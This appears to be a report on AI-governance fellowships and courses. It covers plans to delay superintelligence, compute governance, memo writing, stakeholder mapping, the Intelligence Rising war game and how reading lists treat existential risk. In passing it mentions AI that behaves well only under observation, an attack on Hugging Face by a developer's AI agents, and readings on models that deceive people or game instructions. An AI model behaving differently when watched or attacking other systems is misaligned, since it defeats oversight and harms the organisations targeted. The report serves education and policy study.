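The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on whether regulators could tell a safe expert-level AI from one that merely behaves well under observation. If they could, Plan S would give up billions of hours of useful research, but if they couldn't, Plan A would fill the world's data centres with the unsafe AI it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

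Participants also ask what both plans would need before a crisis, and the answer is clearer. Both would need a register of chips, tested monitoring equipment, trained inspectors and a working channel to the Chinese government. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work on them together.

### Why both plans depend on chips

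Both plans rely on compute governance. BlueDot's optional reading includes the standard account of it, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which bases the case for compute governance on four properties of chips. Chips are easy to count, they come from few suppliers, they are hard to hide in large numbers because big clusters use a great deal of power, and sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. Governments can use these properties to see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial work, and enforce limits.

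Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on chips have drawbacks. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, some harmful models never needed much, and controlling chips gives a government a lot of power. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy, and reviewing the controls periodically. A newer problem, according to BlueDot's page on open-weight models, is that people can now train models with more than 70 billion weights on scattered consumer hardware. A register of large data centres would miss this training. How much this matters depends on how far such models lag behind the most advanced ones.

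Privacy was among the most common objections to Plan A. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who saw a "global panopticon" in a plan to know where all the AI chips are. Inspecting a warehouse of specialised processors intrudes on very few people, but applying the same rules to home computers would intrude on nearly everyone, and pressure to do so would grow as home computers improved.

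### The case for carrying on

Participants may reject both plans if they name a premise the plans share and explain what follows from rejecting it. The most obvious such premise is that superintelligence is near. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats doubt about this premise as the loudest objection and in some ways the best. It quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole scenario implausible and doubts that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. If Lee is right, a decade of joint controls would be a needlessly burdensome response to a problem that ordinary regulation could handle.

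Another shared premise is that a government frightened enough to restrain AI companies would leave them in private hands. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government wouldn't take them over, since it has the legal tools and voters dislike the companies. The omission seems serious because nationalisation would give one president the concentrated power that Plan A is designed to prevent.

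The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates two kinds of criticism. Some critics accept a plan's goals but argue that it would fail to reach them. Others object that the plan would destroy things they value. Keeping the two apart helps participants respond to the objection that was raised, since evidence that a plan's monitoring devices work does not address a worry about liberty.

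Participants return to the question in the fifth unit, where BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* assigns a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose, who argues that a pause would backfire in three ways. Safety researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on weak models, progress would jump when the pause ended, and research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. These objections apply more strongly to Plan S than to Plan A, which was designed partly to address them. Plan A keeps improving the models that researchers study, destroys surplus chips if the deal fails, and includes China from the start, though it is uncertain whether it would overcome the objections in practice.

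Nick Bostrom's paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence, also assigned, makes a different case. It considers only people now alive, who will all die eventually unless something like superintelligence prevents it, so delay also leads to deaths. In an invented example, a person has a 10% chance of dying in the next ten years and would live another 400 years after a safe launch. Launching today with a 30% risk of killing everyone gives 0.7 × 400, or 280 expected years. If waiting ten years cut the risk to 15%, the total would be roughly 10 + (0.9 × 0.85 × 400), or 316, and waiting would be better. If waiting cut the risk only to 28%, the total would be about 269, and launching today would be better.

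The result depends on how much the delay improves safety, so BlueDot asks participants what they would do with the time. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, who are most of what is at stake for many of those who fear extinction. BlueDot also assigns Bostrom's pages on the "theory of second best", an idea from economics. A policy that would help in its ideal form can do harm in the imperfect form that governments manage to adopt.

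BlueDot's optional readings include Dean Ball's framework for private governance, which would regulate AI while development continues. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers, and a developer that chose certification would get protection from some lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. Private bodies can hire engineers at market salaries and rewrite a standard in weeks, while an agency may need more than a year. Competition between these bodies could also show which standards work.

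It could just as easily reveal which certifier is easiest to please. Before the 2008 crash, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. Gabriel Weil criticizes developer-paid verifiers on similar grounds and proposes compulsory liability insurance, with the insurers doing the assessment. An insurer that misses a danger loses its own money, which gives it a much better incentive, at least for harms it could afford to cover. No company could pay out after a catastrophe that killed millions, so premiums would understate the risks that worry supporters of Plans A and S.

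A company can also restrain itself. Participants read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including an appendix on how its commitments depend on competitors, alongside an essay by Joe Carlsmith on individual and collective restraint. A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Collective restraint avoids this but raises the question of who decides whether a laboratory may proceed, which Carlsmith calls "greenlighting". Ball, Weil, MIRI and the AI Futures Project each answer it differently.

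### What participants write

BlueDot Impact's written tasks follow this sequence. The fourth unit asks for a one-page brief on surviving an intelligence explosion, which should describe the features a framework needs rather than draft legislation. BlueDot suggests repairs such as sunset clauses and triggers for escalation. A good brief on Plan A might start with the meetings at which two governments agree to raise the ceiling. If capabilities jumped between meetings, the ceiling would be out of date before anyone discussed it. An automatic halt triggered by a test result would fix that, but false alarms would be expensive and whoever designed the test would gain a great deal of power. Participants tend to forget that last kind of problem, and BlueDot has them ask who would oversee the overseers.

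The fifth unit replaces the brief with a one-page position statement. On slowing development, participants either choose a mechanism or defend continued development. They specify what would be restricted, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would allow a restart. They then apply the mechanism to OpenAI's account of how it paces its work, and work out what it would have stopped and what would have continued or moved elsewhere. They must also answer the best objection from Bostrom or Belrose and identify where they are least sure.

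For the statement on open-weight models, participants also say what would change their minds, and check that their position fits the strategic vision they chose earlier. Someone who supports both Plan A and the free release of all model weights would find a contradiction, because Plan A keeps powerful models in monitored data centres and a released model can run anywhere. One of the assigned readings estimates that open models are six to nine months behind closed ones, so limits on the leading companies alone might gain less than a year.

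GovAI's programme for officials accepts either an op-ed or a short policy memo, which exercise different skills. An op-ed makes one argument to the public and needs a timely reason for publication. A memo goes to one person with a decision to make, so its writer has to know what that person can do. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* ran from early September to early December 2026, long enough for a participant to draft early and revise, though the three hours of weekly reading take up some of the same evenings.

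Some programs set aside time for longer writing projects. Deep Dive, a course for people who have finished an introductory one, has eight weekly sessions with two to four hours of reading each, followed by three weeks for a capstone project, which participants can extend if it is ambitious. The policy lead of ENAIS, a European AI safety network, designed the course with a Talos fellow, and the pilot group produced papers. GovAI's summer fellows in Washington have more time. They spend June to August on a research project under expert supervision, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

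### A memo, before and after

A policy memo usually starts with the recommendation. It then explains the problem, sets out the options (including doing nothing), gives the reasons for preferring one, addresses the main objection and ends with the next step. The writer should also state the criteria for judging the options, which beginners often leave out. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is a good model for stating criteria. Its recommendations must be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous, must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and must not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

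Suppose a fellow has compared Plans A and S and wants an imaginary senator to act. A first attempt might look like this:

> To: Senator Reyes
>
> Subject: AI 2040 and the future of AI governance
>
> AI is advancing faster than ever and may threaten humanity's survival. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Others favour a complete moratorium, while critics fear that both approaches would harm innovation. Verification remains a key challenge, so policymakers should work with industry, academia and international partners to develop robust verification methods and ensure that AI benefits everyone.

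Every sentence is defensible, and the senator can do nothing with any of them. A second draft could read:

> To: Senator Reyes, Commerce Committee
>
> From: AI policy fellow
>
> Date: 7 December 2026
>
> Subject: Decision by 18 December on testing data-centre inspections
>
> I recommend that you introduce a bill in January telling the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to spend $40 million over two years testing whether inspectors can establish what a large AI data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. Any deal with China to limit AI would require each side to check the other. Existing equipment can support some checks, but others need new hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* found that governments could have it within a few years if they worked at it seriously. If a crisis comes first, the president may have to choose between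 a deal nobody can check and no deal. You have three options. The first is to wait for industry, which costs nothing now, but companies have little reason to build tools that mainly serve governments. The second is to fund a trial, which commits the country to no treaty, and better chip tracking would help enforce export controls in any case. The third is to call for a treaty now, which sends the strongest signal, but colleagues would have to accept a forecast that many reject. I prefer the trial because it is useful whether or not that forecast is right. The main objection will be that data-centre owners fear leaks, so the bill should use only large sites that volunteer and bar inspectors from customers' data. To test the inspectors, a separate team will try to hide a training run. If inspectors still miss it after two years, the programme should end. If you agree, I will request draft text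 this week and approach possible cosponsors from the other party.

| First draft | Second draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The subject line names a topic | It names a decision and a date | The senator knows at once why the memo is on the desk |
| Opens with the importance of AI | Opens with the request | Many readers stop after one paragraph |
| Summarises Plan A and its rivals | Describes a gap that several plans share | The senator can agree without believing in superintelligence by 2040 |
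| "Policymakers" should act | One agency acts, with a sum and a time limit | Nobody is responsible for a task given to everybody |
| Gives no alternatives | Gives three, including waiting | The senator can see what the recommendation gives up |
| Wants "robust" mechanisms | Has a team try to cheat | The programme can fail, and Congress will know if it does |
| Mentions that critics exist | Answers one critic in the design of the bill | The senator will meet that critic first |

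The second draft still has faults. Its $40 million figure is invented, where a real memo would need an estimate from the agency. The draft also omits the separate appropriation that the bill would need. A supervisor who had worked in the Senate would quickly notice that omission, while a group of eight newcomers might never notice it.

### Reviewing drafts, and the use of AI

Because of that difference, it matters who reviews the work. BlueDot uses peer comments, and IAPS provides mentors. Deep Dive falls between the two, with a recommended weekly consultation call during the project. GovAI's public requirements for its evening programme don't specify a memo length or a round of revision.

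They also contain no rule on AI-written drafts, and neither do BlueDot's instructions for its briefs and position statements. BlueDot expects some use of AI, since it suggests the chatbot Claude as a critic of participants' career plans. The lack of a rule on drafting is harder to defend, because a current model can produce something close to the second memo in under a minute from the reading list and a short prompt, including options, an objection and an appropriate note of uncertainty. A polished memo is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it can compare two plans.

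A ban on drafting with AI would be hard to enforce and would prepare participants badly for offices where colleagues use it every day. Organisers could instead collect the first and final drafts and ask for the reason behind each change, or have the writer defend the recommendation aloud, as GovAI's interview exam allows. A participant who can explain why the second memo omits Plan A has probably done the thinking, even if AI wrote the text.

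## Stakeholder engagement, role-play and simulation

Stakeholder engagement means finding out who can decide on a policy, block it or carry it out, what each of them wants and what evidence each accepts, then talking to them while the proposal can still change. Without it, even a good memo can fail because it goes to somebody who cannot act on it, or because a person nobody consulted stops the proposal. Programmes teach this skill through introductions, work on real proposals and role-play.

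### A map for one measure

Suppose a fellow is working on a federal law that would require frontier developers to report serious incidents within five days, including those involving unreleased models. A first stakeholder map might have six entries. The fellow can look up each stakeholder's powers, but the last two columns are guesses to test in conversation.

| Actor | Power over the measure | Probable aim | Evidence likely to persuade |
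|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the House committee that receives the bill | Decides whether it gets a markup | A bill that can pass with votes from both parties | A cosponsor from the other party; a recent incident |
| White House | Can veto the bill and review the agency's rules | Security without slowing American companies | A cost estimate; advice from security officials |
| Frontier developers | Can lobby against it; would have to write the reports | One national rule, and secrecy for what they report | A draft form, and the hours it takes to complete |
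| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if it receives the reports | Carries out the law, well or badly | Staff, money and a clear definition of an incident | A trial run using past incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois | Run their own reporting laws; can rally their members of Congress | To keep those laws | A comparison showing what the federal duty adds |
| Companies that AI agents might attack, such as Hugging Face | No formal power, but can testify | Early warning and technical details | A case in which a report would have limited the damage |

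The most likely conflict is between the developers and the states. If developers will support the bill only when it replaces state laws, that dispute could keep it from passing even though everyone agrees on what counts as an incident. A fellow who notices this early could propose a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place, though developers would then have less reason to support the bill.

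The agency is easy to overlook because it has no vote. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the same center would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the center had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time. A reporting law would also depend on the agency having enough staff.

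Talking to a likely victim could lead the fellow to change the measure. In July, Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents before OpenAI noticed the attack, so a report from OpenAI would have come too late to serve as a warning. Hugging Face's security staff might care more about having a contact at each developer who can say at once whether an attacking agent is theirs, and the fellow is unlikely to learn this from a reading list.

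Beginners often list "industry" as a single stakeholder, even though a large developer with a compliance department could tolerate a deadline that would worry a small one. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for a fellow to contact each one.

### Meeting the people on the map

Horizon builds these contacts into its training. According to Binghamton University, fellows meet dozens of specialists from across the policy world during the closing weekend in Washington. Each fellow then chooses which organisations to pursue, and Horizon provides introductions, comments on applications and interview preparation. Past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee and the Commerce Department, both of which could have a say in an incident-reporting law. Preparing for an interview is useful practice because fellows have to find out what an office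 cares about and explain what they could add. The practice is fairly gentle, though, since an office that may gain a fellow whose salary Horizon pays has a reason to be friendly that opponents of a bill lack.

GovAI mixes participants from different political backgrounds and brings in officials and former company staff. A Republican aide can tell a Democratic one over dinner which phrase in a draft would lose votes. Former employees can often speak more frankly than a company's lobbyists about how it handles an incident, though their knowledge goes out of date.

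This makes networking part of the curriculum, and knowing whom to call can save a newcomer weeks. But fellows learn less reliably from contacts than from texts, because what they learn depends on whom they meet, and a small circle can repeat the same views to each new cohort. Some critics also worry about the influence funders gain through these networks.

In the Aspen Institute's *AI Civic Action Accelerator*, run by Aspen Policy Academy, participants work on their own proposals. The free, part-time programme has six sessions and is for individuals and teams who already have an early-stage idea about civic uses or effects of AI, such as young people's safety online or jobs lost to automation. Participants who bring a draft can revise it after each conversation, which they couldn't do if they only studied other people's plans. The approach suits local problems especially well, because it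 is easier to meet a school board than White House officials. BlueDot Impact asks much less of participants in its last unit, where they choose something to do within 30 days, such as contacting someone in the field.

### An oversight board with imaginary powers

In the first discussion of BlueDot Impact's governance course, participants sit on a fictional oversight board with a kind of government backing that no real board of this type has yet. After reading about the July attack, they have to make a decision, which is harder than finding faults in a document. They also learn that a group can quickly agree that a company's evidence is weak and then disagree about what to do next.

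The drawback is that a board with enough authority hardly needs to persuade anyone. The second unit partly corrects this by having participants map the legal powers that institutions actually have. A facilitator could also run the discussion again without the board's power to block a release. Members would then have to work out who else could put pressure on the company and what would convince them to do so.

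### A round of Intelligence Rising

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which participants act as governments, companies or agencies in an unfolding scenario. Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running exercises about AI, dates from 2018. It grew out of a three-person role-play that the researcher Shahar Avin joined in Oxford in 2017, according to the exercise's page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A session usually has four to 12 players and takes about four hours.

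In the standard version, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, describes four to six rounds, each taking about half an hour to play and covering two years. A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by holding a three-point lead in one of its powers or its budget for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety work.

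An invented opening round shows how the rules fit together:

1. The teams spend ten minutes planning and negotiating. Each chooses two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects.
2. Alphabet publicly opens a research centre in Europe to attract talent, and secretly strengthens its cyber defences. It puts three units of talent into a general language model. Meanwhile China secretly tries to hack Alphabet.
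3. The game master, who runs the session, rolls dice for each action, and every 5 or 6 counts as a success. With one die per unit of talent, and if a single success is enough, Alphabet's chance of getting its model is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.
4. The model brings Alphabet another unit of talent and lets it develop new products. One adds to its budget, while a capability for automated propaganda would add to its soft power.
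5. The game master tells China privately whether the hack worked, then describes the new state of the world to everyone. Two years have passed, and stability may have dropped.

With four units of talent on its next project, Alphabet's chance of success would rise to about 80%, so early leads tend to grow. The United States also holds an election every second round, which the game master decides by rolling dice and considering events such as unemployment. Axios quotes Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, as saying that much depends on which party holds power in Washington.

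After the last round, the game master reveals what the teams did in secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they thought were wrong. This debrief helps players learn, because a player whose treaty collapsed may not know until then who broke it.

A four-hour game is twice as long as one of BlueDot's discussions, so a weekly seminar would have to set aside an afternoon for it. Student groups have played a simpler game of the same kind. *AGI development role playing game* gives instructions for five rounds of 30 to 40 minutes and adds the AI alignment community as a team. The organisers write each team's goals and weaknesses, which makes the game easy to run but gives them even more control over what happens.

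### What the facilitators concluded

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. University courses, other training courses and student groups arranged 19 of the games, and AI companies arranged four.

In the games, races usually made the world less stable. In quite a few games, when one side was close to radically transformative AI (AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did), the side that was behind attacked, often by hacking. Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common moves. Government teams tended to respond to problems that companies had already caused, and some were still working on misinformation while the companies were close to building the most powerful systems. Teams rarely agreed to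 slow down or develop AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed to thorough checks on one another.

At the last step, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew the arguments for caution, and some groups had paused development earlier in the game. Still, a player at the end of a long afternoon may be curious to see what happens and risks nothing by rolling the dice, while a chief executive making the real decision would have much more to lose.

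The conclusions come from the recollections of the three people who ran the games. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each session, but they completed forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Before the study, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a document built from that person's own forms. The three then separately answered three questions about lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns and changes in their own views. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped the answers and discussed them.

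Listing their answers separately was a sensible precaution, because it kept the most confident person from setting the agenda. But the three were still not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years. They had also helped design the game, and they wrote the paper, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the findings are that something happened "often" or "in most games", without a count. A war over Taiwan is easier to remember than a dull game in which two companies cooperated, so memory alone could make dramatic endings seem more common than they were.

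The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. All five conference games were held at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. Twenty-one of the in-person games were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none were in China. The facilitators observed that teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but this is better evidence of what Western players believe about China than of what its government would do.

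The facilitators had the impression that players left with more humility about planning and a better sense of other actors' motives. The team has also surveyed players before and after games, which is a better way to find out what they learned.

### Whether the rules create the race

A critic could object that players mistake the designers' assumptions for discoveries, and the rules give this objection a lot of support. A team wins by getting ahead or by building transformative AI, and no team wins by keeping the world stable without it. The designers also set up the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. When players race and governments fall behind, the result partly reflects the rules. The facilitators' finding that nationalising AI companies is harder in America than in China has the same flaw, because they make an American government team pass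 extra checks first.

Facilitators also have a lot of discretion. They decide how safe an advanced system turns out to be, and after a treaty they may secretly ask each team whether it wants to cheat. Some players might never have thought of cheating otherwise.

CSER lists making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among the game's aims. That is reasonable for training, but it makes the game poorly suited as a neutral test of whether those risks are real. Yet Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presents the simulations as validating fears that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. An optional reading in BlueDot's second unit, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that talk of an "AI race" rests on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling. If so, teaching future officials to expect a race could help cause one.

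Participants can design simulations of their own. *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) describes a board game made as a final project for a governance course. Players run competing American AI laboratories and can lose to foreign rivals, a government takeover or a rogue AI. The game won a prize for the best interactive project.

The designers have answered parts of the objection. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, accept that the game assumes fast progress and say they stress this in every debrief. They chose the pace partly for drama and partly because leaders would need practice if transformative AI arrived within decades. They also concede that the focus on powerful actors leaves out marginalised people, and suggest that other versions could include them. In the later study, the facilitators add that real progress turned out closer to the game's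 pace than they had expected. They defend the small cast by arguing that a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI. In early trials, teams without advanced AI research or authority over it rarely changed the outcome.

The reply about pace is strong, and stronger given progress since 2024, but fast progress does not show that states will attack one another over it. The early trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because a game that ends with transformative AI favours those who can build it. The designers' better defence is that players can attempt almost any action, and sometimes try a treaty or a pause. Avin and colleagues also cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Those predictions could be checked against real outcomes, which do not yet exist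 for a game about future AI.

Designers could test the objection by changing the rules so that every team wins whenever global stability stays above five. If players still raced, it would be harder to blame the scoring. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing frontier AI, and they left games that used it out of the study. Government teams that struggled to invent good policies in the older games might do better with a list of options.

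### Smaller exercises

Even with fairer rules, Intelligence Rising would teach little about the stakeholder map of an incident-reporting bill. A team usually has two or three players, so one small group stands in for the committee chair, the White House and the agency, and can agree in ten minutes. Emergency planners have a similar complaint about ordinary tabletop exercises. One planner interviewed for *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) said the exercises deal with "a kind of blank human", without the social meanings that shape real decisions. The study finds simulations run with AI agents most useful when planners can observe a familiar starting situation, change something they control and discuss the results in practical terms.

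An exercise on incident reporting could meet all three conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend narrower games about specific risks. A facilitator could give each participant one row of the stakeholder map. The scenario could start on a Friday evening, when a developer's engineer finds that the company's agents have broken into another firm. The developer's lawyer wants to wait, the victim wants technical details, and the agency has one analyst on duty. The group would record how many hours pass before somebody who can help learns what happened, then replay the evening with a 24-hour reporting deadline instead of a five-day one. If the delay stayed the same because the analyst could not read the agents' logs, the players would have a reason to ask Congress for staff before asking for a shorter deadline.

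## How reading lists are assembled and how they present existential risk

The first weeks of reading shape the picture of AI that participants bring to a role-play or memo. Few organisers compile that reading from scratch, because student volunteers have little time around exams and several complete syllabuses are free online. In early 2025, BlueDot's pitch to applicants, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, offered "a widely recommended curriculum" to people who didn't know where to start. Organisers who are equally unsure have good reason to borrow an existing curriculum.

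### Copies and adaptations

BASIS, a student AI safety group at Berkeley, acknowledges that it adapted its autumn 2025 syllabus from Harvard's. In the weeks on AI's foundations and its risks, it kept seven of Harvard's eight items, with the same page ranges and time estimates. Both groups read *An overview of catastrophic AI risks* from the bottom of page 8 to page 11 and from page 38 to page 40. Those pages cover deliberate misuse and AI systems that seek power. Neither group assigns the chapters on arms races and on accidents inside careless organisations, so participants meet those subjects only in the summary. Somebody at Harvard presumably made these cuts to fit a two-hour meeting, and they now shape what Berkeley students read too.

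Berkeley replaced Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with a more technical paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues that makes a similar case, and it added an international scientific report on AI safety. But it was working from an old edition of the Harvard list, which AISST (2025) had already revised for the summer to include a newer analysis of whether developers can keep scaling up models until 2030. The revised week on risks opened with the same scientific report and directed students to its pages on jobs, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries, as well as those on misuse and loss of control. Berkeley put the report last, without page numbers, so a student short of time would probably never reach those subjects.

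The Deep Dive course was a more deliberate adaptation. According to *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025), its two designers drew heavily on *Regulating AI: Legal and Policy Perspectives*, a draft curriculum from an organisation named Legal Priorities. Kambar and Rafael at first considered teaching the draft as it stood, but decided that it would mainly benefit lawyers in the United States. They wanted a more global course with more on governance. The eight main sessions now run from alignment through disinformation and warfare to international coordination, and the sessions on AI and the law and on counterarguments are optional.

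AIGS, a Canadian group that works on AI safety policy, recommends taking BlueDot's *AI Governance Fundamentals* before its own course. The AIGS course assumes that background, so it can focus on Canadian institutions, what middle powers can do, and whether to influence policy from inside or outside government. This reliance is a weakness because BlueDot keeps changing its course, while AIGS last updated its own in October 2025 and says it lacks the capacity to keep it current. Canadian newcomers' knowledge of the arguments for and against catastrophic risk therefore depends on which year they took BlueDot's course.

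Borrowing readings saves work and lets people from different programmes discuss the same texts, but it also narrows the range of views they encounter. Someone who reads with the Berkeley group and later takes BlueDot's course may feel that two independent programmes have reached the same conclusion, when both started from a small stock of texts by people who know each other's work. Five of the readings in the first four weeks of the older AISST list were also required in BlueDot's 2023 course. These were standard texts at the time, so the overlap doesn't prove that either list came from the other, but it can still give readers the impression of independent agreement.

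Much of Abungu's syllabus for ILINA comes from different sources than the other lists. Participants read *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case over what an airline's chatbot told a passenger about refunds, along with articles of the EU's AI Act and a European expert report on liability. Abungu also suggests an essay on why countries in the Global South should care about advanced AI. But for the class on catastrophic risk, participants read the same paper by Ngo and colleagues that Berkeley assigns. Ngo's writing is also on Harvard's list and on BlueDot's 2023 and 2026 lists. Even a fairly independent syllabus tends to rely on the same few writers for the argument that AI could be catastrophic.

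### BlueDot's list in 2023 and in December 2026

BlueDot Impact said in *AI Governance (2023)* that its course would bring participants up to speed on "extreme risks from AI". In the schedule recorded in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, two of the eight weeks covered catastrophic risk and alignment. They took up 160 minutes of about 11 and a half hours of required reading, or 23%. Of the 34 required items in the first seven weeks, BlueDot wrote seven, Holden Karnofsky wrote three, and Ben Garfinkel, whom BlueDot thanks for advice on the course, wrote one.

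None of those 34 items remains on the required list of December 2026.

| Subject | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | A week of introductory videos and essays | No introduction; participants judge tests and a system card |
| Why AI might act against people | Most of two weeks | No session of its own |
| Law | Proposals for safety standards and frontier regulation | Incident-reporting laws, openings for US legislation, China's standards, Britain's options |
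| Relations between states | Chip controls, competition for talent, ways to verify a treaty | Plans A and S, a draft treaty, deterrence through sabotage |
| Slowing development | One essay in a week of miscellaneous proposals | Half a unit, with required arguments on both sides |
| Doubts that the danger is real | Optional | Optional |

The new list is better on what governments and companies have done, partly because they had done so little by 2023. A participant in 2023 could read a proposal for regulating frontier AI but not a reporting law that might apply to a real attack. Coverage of slowing down AI development has improved most. BlueDot Impact chose four different kinds of document on the subject: a public appeal from employees of frontier companies, one company's conditional promise, another's account of what it did, and a draft treaty.

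The biggest loss is the argument for expecting AI to cause trouble. In 2023, the third week covered that argument, from models that learn to deceive people to the shortage of researchers working on the problem, and a newcomer could challenge any step of it. BlueDot Impact now teaches most of this in other courses. *Unit 1* of its technical course includes Cotra's essay and a reading on how AI can satisfy the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. *Unit 4* of an introductory course pairs the same essay with *What failure looks like*, a 2019 account of how people could gradually lose control of AI.

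This division of labour would work well if everyone took the courses in order, but BlueDot Impact doesn't require people to take another course before the governance one. Someone could therefore write a page on whether governments should halt frontier development without having read why anyone expects a capable AI system to acquire harmful aims. They would have read METR's investigation of the July attack, but it doesn't explain this.

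The governance course now presents alignment partly as an idea to question. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* listed Michael Nielsen's essay on existential risk from superintelligence as optional. The essay asks whether alignment is the right goal. By December it was required, and Nielsen's companion piece, *Which Future?*, had taken its place as optional reading. The course no longer includes an introduction to alignment, although Nielsen's critique makes most sense to readers who have had one.

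At some point after October 2024, the reading list for BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covered a wider range than either the 2023 or the 2026 list, so the range has not narrowed steadily since 2023. Participants had to read an essay arguing that transformative AI is very hard to achieve and an optimistic one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The 22 optional readings included articles on wrongful arrests and on an Israeli targeting system, as well as "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known academic critique of large language models.

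In December 2026, readings sceptical of existential risk are optional again. BlueDot Impact suggests only the policy part of *AI as Normal Technology*, so participants who follow the suggestion get the recommendations without the chapters on why AI may spread slowly. The required readings include several narrower doubts. One text argues that whether a capability is dangerous depends on where people use it, and another offers a way to measure how much risk an open model adds to what already exists. Nora Belrose and Nick Bostrom supply objections to a pause. Participants will therefore have practised arguing about how to respond to existential risk much more than about whether it is real.

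### Seven lists, counted

Counting sessions gives a rough check on these impressions. The count below includes one university course, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), which professors of law, political science and computer science teach at Stanford. The course has some ties to the AI safety world, since one instructor has advised the US AI Safety Institute and another helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. Brown's student group appears twice because its reading list for autumn 2025 (BAIST, 2025) was quite different from the one it used the following spring.

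Each session counts once, under the subject that dominates its title and required reading:

- **Extinction or loss of control** includes general overviews of catastrophic risk.
- **Present harms** are those already happening, such as bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and lost jobs.
- **Geopolitics** covers war, rivalry and agreements between states.
- **Law** covers regulation, liability and comparisons of national rules.
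- **Other** takes everything else, including how AI works, testing, compute, company policies, comparisons of broad strategies, research methods and careers.

A reading counts as sceptical if it argues that catastrophic risk is overstated or that transformative AI is far off. Arguing against one policy, such as a pause, is not enough. The Brown and Deep Dive rows are based only on session titles.

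| Programme | Sessions | Extinction or loss of control | Present harms | Geopolitics | Law | Other | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2023 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Optional |
| BlueDot Impact, December 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Optional |
| BAIST, autumn 2025 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Not coded |
| BAIST, spring 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Not coded |
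| Abungu (ILINA), 2025 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | Optional |
| Kambar and colleagues (Deep Dive), 2025 | 8, plus 3 optional | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Optional session |
| Persily and colleagues (Stanford), 2025, lectures 1–16 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | Required |

The six lists from outside the university have 51 main sessions between them. Only five are mainly about extinction or loss of control, while ten are about law. Only one is about present harms, compared with four of Stanford's 16 lectures. Deep Dive's session on political institutions and Stanford's lecture on energy and infrastructure could also be classed as covering present harms, but counting both would still leave a large gap. The six lists come from only four organisations, two of which appear twice, so the totals don't describe fellowships in general.

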